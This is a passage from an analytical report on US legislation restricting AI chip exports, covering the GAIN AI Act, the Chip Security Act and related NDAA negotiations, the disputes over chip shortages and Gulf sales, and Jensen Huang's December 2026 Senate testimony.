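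The American company's position changed the most between the Senate's NDAA text and the later bills. If the UAE had been a country of concern under the Senate text, the certification would have applied to the company too, although the text does not specify how a right of first refusal would work when an American company ships its own chips to its own data centre. Under the later bills, a "trusted United States person" could send chips without the usual licence to any country that was not a country of concern, as long as it still owned and controlled them once they were running.

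To qualify as trusted, a company would have needed security measures against diversion and an annual audit or attestation. It could not have put most of its computing power outside the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could have held no more than 10% of the company. Emirati or Saudi shareholders would not have counted towards that limit. The Senate bill also called for favoring chips from factories that help revive American chipmaking.

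Microsoft could have benefited a great deal in the UAE, but BIS gave it a similar exemption there in July 2026 without the bill.

### Were American buyers going short?

The September text opens with the sponsors' reasons. They wrote that demand for advanced chips far exceeded supply, that Americans had to wait "many months, if not longer", and that start-ups and universities should be in the best position to innovate. They blamed sales to arms-embargoed countries and to countries with "a close relationship" with such countries. That phrase could describe the Gulf states, and the text contains no closer reference to them. When the Senate passed the bill, Warren spoke only of China, and the aim, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren*, was that small businesses and start-ups "aren't forced to wait in line behind China's tech giants".

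The other reason was the H20, a chip that the Trump administration first planned to block from sale to China in 2025, then allowed after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied at Mar-a-Lago. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the bill as an attempt to deal with that reversal. In its September statement, ARI also linked the bill to the reversal, and added that the administration was considering letting Nvidia sell China its newer Blackwell chips. The H20 explains the bill's bandwidth test better than the Gulf deals do, since the chips going to Humain and G42 would have qualified without that test.

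Some evidence points to a shortage. ARI said Nvidia's Blackwell chips were booked out about 12 months ahead in late 2024, according to Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales*. Huang told investors in 2025 that "everything is sold out", though Nvidia later distinguished between chip sales and cloud rentals. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that since 2022 many more customers had wanted Nvidia's chips than its manufacturer, TSMC, could make chips for.

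Nvidia denied that its American customers faced shortages and said that selling H20s had "no impact" on its supply of other products. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in July 2025 that he saw no chip shortage. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued that long waits might be normal for advanced GPUs. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power rather than chips, and Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said power might be his company's bottleneck too.

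Hood and Jassy had good reason to be accurate with investors, but they run two of the largest buyers in the market. Their experience is weak evidence about a university that wants a few hundred chips, and the public argument included hardly any evidence on small buyers. Long waits for Blackwells in late 2024 look real, but showing that sales to China caused them is harder. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed out that H20s use the same components as Nvidia's other chips and come from the same factories, so Nvidia could in theory make more Blackwells instead. That argument is a good one for new production, but selling H20s already in a warehouse would not displace any Blackwell production.

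If Nvidia is right that American buyers are not short of chips, it should have been able to certify that it had no backlog, and that condition would have been little burden.

### Would first refusal have hurt American chipmakers?

Brookings, a think tank, argues that a right of first refusal lowers what foreign buyers will offer. A Chinese company might spend weeks negotiating for 10,000 chips, then lose them to an American company at the last minute. Knowing this, the Chinese company would bid less or buy elsewhere. Brookings adds that public notice of pending deals would help foreign chipmakers undercut American ones.

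This is a real drawback, but it would have been confined to countries of concern, where buyers already risk losing a deal if Commerce refuses a licence. In a shortage, Nvidia could sell the same chips at full price to Americans who were waiting for them. The objection to public notice is fair for the September text, which required exporters to disclose the price and quantity. It is much weaker for S. 3150, which would not have required exporters to publish sensitive details such as customers' names, contract terms or prices. The House bill has no such protection.

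Brookings also objects to vague wording. An exporter would have had to certify that it could not "reasonably foresee" a backlog in the next 12 months, and officials might judge that prediction harshly once a backlog had appeared. A delay at a factory the exporter did not control could cause one. S. 3150 partly addresses this objection by requiring that the prediction be judged by what the company knew at the time, and by counting only documented orders that the company could not fill within "commercially standard" lead times. The September text included neither provision. But the standard lead time for a new chip in a tight market is debatable, and BIS would have had to settle it by regulation.

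CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* objects that the bill would "resurrect key features" of the AI Diffusion Rule, and calls it protectionism that would restrict even chips that pose no threat to national security. The comparison is partly fair to the Senate's NDAA text, which would have required licences for exports to nearly every country but, unlike the rule, set no caps on sales. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Gamble*, the rule's middle tier alone held some 150 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The later versions of the GAIN AI Act singled out about two dozen. Like the rule, they aimed to keep at least half of the computing power at home, but only as a condition that companies could accept in return for an exemption.

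The protectionism charge is harder to dismiss, since the bill's purpose was to put American buyers first. Supporters replied that doing so also served national security. Brad Carson, ARI's president, argued that as long as chips are scarce, every advanced chip sold abroad is one that the US "cannot use to accelerate American R&D and economic growth". His argument applies equally to chips sold in Riyadh and Shanghai, but the bill's sponsors never extended it to Gulf sales.

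### Who stood to gain?

Microsoft supported the bill, according to Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips*. The company's finance chief had said it was not short of chips, so the exemption for trusted companies may have mattered more to it than the right of first refusal. Other large cloud companies could have gained in the same way. None of the leading AI developers had published a formal position by October 2025. MacKenzie told Transformer that the developers feared Nvidia would move them "to the back of the line". That might be true, but their silence is weak evidence that they supported the bill.

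The start-ups and universities that the sponsors wanted to help might have gained less than large companies. Under S. 3150, an American buyer would have had to take "material steps" to complete a purchase within 15 business days of asking, which is easier for a company with plenty of cash. If several American buyers wanted the same chips, the bill would have given officials no power to choose among them, so Nvidia could have turned down a Chinese buyer and sold all the chips to Microsoft.

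## How far did the two bills get, and what moved or stopped them?

Neither bill had become law by 3 December 2026. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it in December after the White House and Nvidia opposed it. The Chip Security Act has advanced more slowly but is still pending. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, and its supporters want it included in the defence bill that Congress is now finishing. Lawmakers pursued both bills because of smuggling and sales to China, and the Gulf deals had almost no visible influence on either.

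### The GAIN AI Act in the 2025 defence bill

Each chamber passes its own version of the NDAA. Negotiators then agree on a single text, and both chambers vote on that. If only one chamber has passed a provision, the negotiators can drop it without a recorded vote.

The Senate passed its version of the defense bill by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, *ICYMI* release, 10 October 2025). It included the GAIN AI Act, which would give American companies priority for advanced chips (LaRoss, 2025, *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*). The House's version had no similar provision, and the legal news site Mondaq warned at the time that the Act was far from guaranteed to pass.

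Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill, which they released in early December, according to The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025). The Senate approved the bill on 17 December, and Trump signed it the next day. The vote was again 77 to 20, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *ICYMI* (2025) release on the final bill. The October vote is poor evidence of support for the Act, because senators were voting on about $900 billion of defence spending and the tally was the same without the Act.

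Supporters of the Chip Security Act made a separate attempt to attach it to the same defence bill. That failed too.

### Why did the negotiators drop it?

The GAIN AI Act reportedly met resistance from the White House, according to an article in The Hill reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Nvidia both opposed it. On 3 December 2025, days before the final text appeared, Huang met Trump and Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee. He told reporters that the Act would harm the United States more than the AI Diffusion Rule would.

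Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, put the lobbying against it at $5 million. His figure is hard to check because companies' federal lobbying reports list the bills they lobbied on but give only their total lobbying spending for the quarter. Nvidia clearly tried hard to stop the bill, but it may not have changed anyone's mind, since the White House had its own reason to oppose the bill.

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so the GAIN AI Act's certification would have applied to these sales. The Act could have blocked them whenever chips ran short, so Trump had little reason to support it when he was about to allow the sales.

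The FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese industries, was in the Senate's October text and survived the same negotiations into the final law. The negotiators were evidently willing to be tough on Chinese technology, even though they dropped the GAIN AI Act. That bill also had no House counterpart, which made it easier to drop, so White House opposition may not be the whole explanation.

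Part of the GAIN AI Act's idea survived in regulation. In January 2026 BIS began considering H200 sales to China case by case under a new rule. Exporters must show that American customers will not face shortages, and sales to China cannot exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the rule incorporated the "core principles" of the GAIN AI Act. This is partly right, since the rule protects American supply in general, but it gives no individual American buyer the right to take chips that Nvidia wants to send to China. BIS can also change the rule without asking Congress.

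### The Chip Security Act in 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which handles export controls in the House, approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on 26 March 2026. A week earlier, federal prosecutors had brought an indictment over the alleged smuggling to China of AI servers made by the American company Super Micro, which made it awkward to vote against the bill. But the sponsors had been softening the text since July 2025 and might well have won without the indictment, though perhaps not unanimously.

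Cotton and Huizenga also asked the Commerce Department to start on location checks without waiting for a law. BIS has broad powers to set conditions on exports, so this would be quicker than legislation, but also easier to undo, as the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule showed.

The campaign to use the next defence bill began in earnest on 17 June, when a coalition wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers, asking them to include five AI export control provisions in the NDAA for fiscal 2027 (FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026)). By mid-July the manager's amendment to the Senate's NDAA, a package of changes that the senators in charge of the bill put forward together, included three of the bills that China hawks were promoting: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act.

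The AI OVERWATCH Act would keep the existing ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to countries of concern in place for 18 months. It would require licences for less advanced chips, with no blanket approvals. Before approving those licences, Commerce would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not undermine American supply, divert global chipmaking capacity, break existing controls on users and uses, or help unauthorised parties gain remote access.

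The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give US agencies 90 days to identify the equipment and factories that most need controls, and would require them to repeat the review every year for five years.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, which Banks sponsors in the Senate, keeps American supply as a condition of selling chips to China, as in his earlier GAIN AI Act. Its reference to chipmaking capacity also addresses the concern among the earlier bill's supporters that chips for China take up factory capacity. But his office's summary lists no right of first refusal or notice period for American buyers, and no ban on giving foreign buyers better terms.

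The new bill would also require the Commerce Department to certify American supply, a task the GAIN AI Act left to the exporter. If the department wanted a sale to go ahead, it could probably find a way to provide the certification, but Congress would at least have a statement to challenge.

The Chip Security Act matters most of the three bills for a data centre in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi, because it applies to exports to every foreign country. Banks describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as a limit on sales to "foreign adversaries", and the MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment.

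### An unfinished defence bill

Banks announced on 14 July that he had secured the AI OVERWATCH Act's inclusion in the NDAA. The announcement was premature because the Act was in a manager's amendment, which changes the bill only if the Senate adopts it. That afternoon, Democrats voted against beginning debate on the NDAA because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (*Tech*, 2026).

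The Senate seems to have made little progress on the bill for months afterwards. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version, not one passed by the full Senate. In mid-November, Newsroom America described the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills "under consideration" for the Senate's NDAA.

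The House passed its version of the 2027 NDAA, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). Members had filed amendments in June on chip security, chip exports and chipmaking equipment, but the House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor.

The House's version of the NDAA probably contains none of the three bills. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the bills had been added to the Senate's version. On 27 August, three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to the House's Republican leaders to demand that the final NDAA include the bills. The groups would have had less need to write if the House had already passed the measures.

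That would leave the Chip Security Act in a position similar to the GAIN AI Act's in 2025, relying on negotiators to accept something from the Senate's side. Its one advantage is that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved versions of all three bills with support from both parties. But the dispute over the defence bill now goes well beyond chips. The House's version includes the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to register to vote and which most Democrats oppose.

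### Huang's testimony

Nvidia's own troubles then helped the bills. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Senators wanted to know about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that may have diverted chips to China, and about Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom lawmakers suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

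In May 2025, just after the Gulf trip, Huang had said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. At the hearing, he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. This was his most useful admission for the Chip Security Act's supporters. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. In his written statement, he added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government need to work together to stop it.

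This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that the Chip Security Act addresses a minor problem. But in the statement, Nvidia presents its own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a way to detect smuggling and takes no position on a legal requirement.

The statement also includes the principle that "America should always have access to the most advanced chips first", which matches Banks's position. Exactly a year earlier, Huang had been in Washington criticising the GAIN AI Act. A company can consistently promise to serve Americans first and oppose a law that lets officials check whether it does. But Nvidia can no longer easily object to the Act's goal, though it can still object to how the Act pursues it.

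Scott's change of position may matter more than Huang's, because the negotiators usually want the agreement of the responsible chairman, in this case Scott, before they add a provision from outside the armed services committees. His committee's October and December releases on the 2025 defence bill listed his priorities, and the GAIN AI Act was not among them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time on the day of the hearing.

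Scott gave his reasons in his opening statement, citing smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and Chinese developers using American chips remotely "in places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Critics saw the same risks in the sales to G42 and Humain, but Scott did not mention the Gulf.

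### Will the White House go along?

The administration at first treated the two bills' ideas differently. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but within months the administration was fighting the GAIN AI Act. The difference makes sense for a government that wants to export more chips. A location check lets Nvidia sell to any country the president approves and makes such sales easier to defend, whereas the GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal could have stopped a sale he had already approved.

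The White House has been cooler, however, towards the 2026 bills. Lawfare notes that Trump's AI adviser criticised the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose House version was written by a Republican committee chairman. In July the administration had still not taken a public position on the three bills, according to the report that Banks's office reposted. By late August Chalfant was reporting that the White House opposed all three. Trump had not publicly backed any of them by the day of Huang's testimony.

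The administration has been more willing to act by regulation. The H200 rule protects American supply, and the November 2026 rule on remote access covers Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, including in the Gulf. Both rules overlap with what the AI OVERWATCH Act would require Commerce to certify. But an administration can loosen its own rule when it wants to approve a sale, whereas a statute would bind it and its successors.

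Trump also remains close to Nvidia. Huang testified that the president called him twice in November, during the 11 days between Huang's resignation as chief executive and his reinstatement. Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have little choice but to approve nearly everything in the NDAA. West thinks this would include the chip bills, because Trump wants the defence money and continued funding for the Iran war. That is probably true once a bill reaches the president's desk. But in 2025 negotiators removed the GAIN AI Act before the final votes, so the White House did not need a veto to defeat it, and the same could happen to the chip bills.

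Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. His estimate is not specific to the Chip Security Act, and he expects both sides to make concessions. The Chip Security Act has better prospects than the GAIN AI Act had a year ago because Scott and both parties on the House committee support it, but White House opposition is still a serious obstacle.

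The Senate Banking Committee has also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. This Congress ends 17 days later, on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced in the next one.
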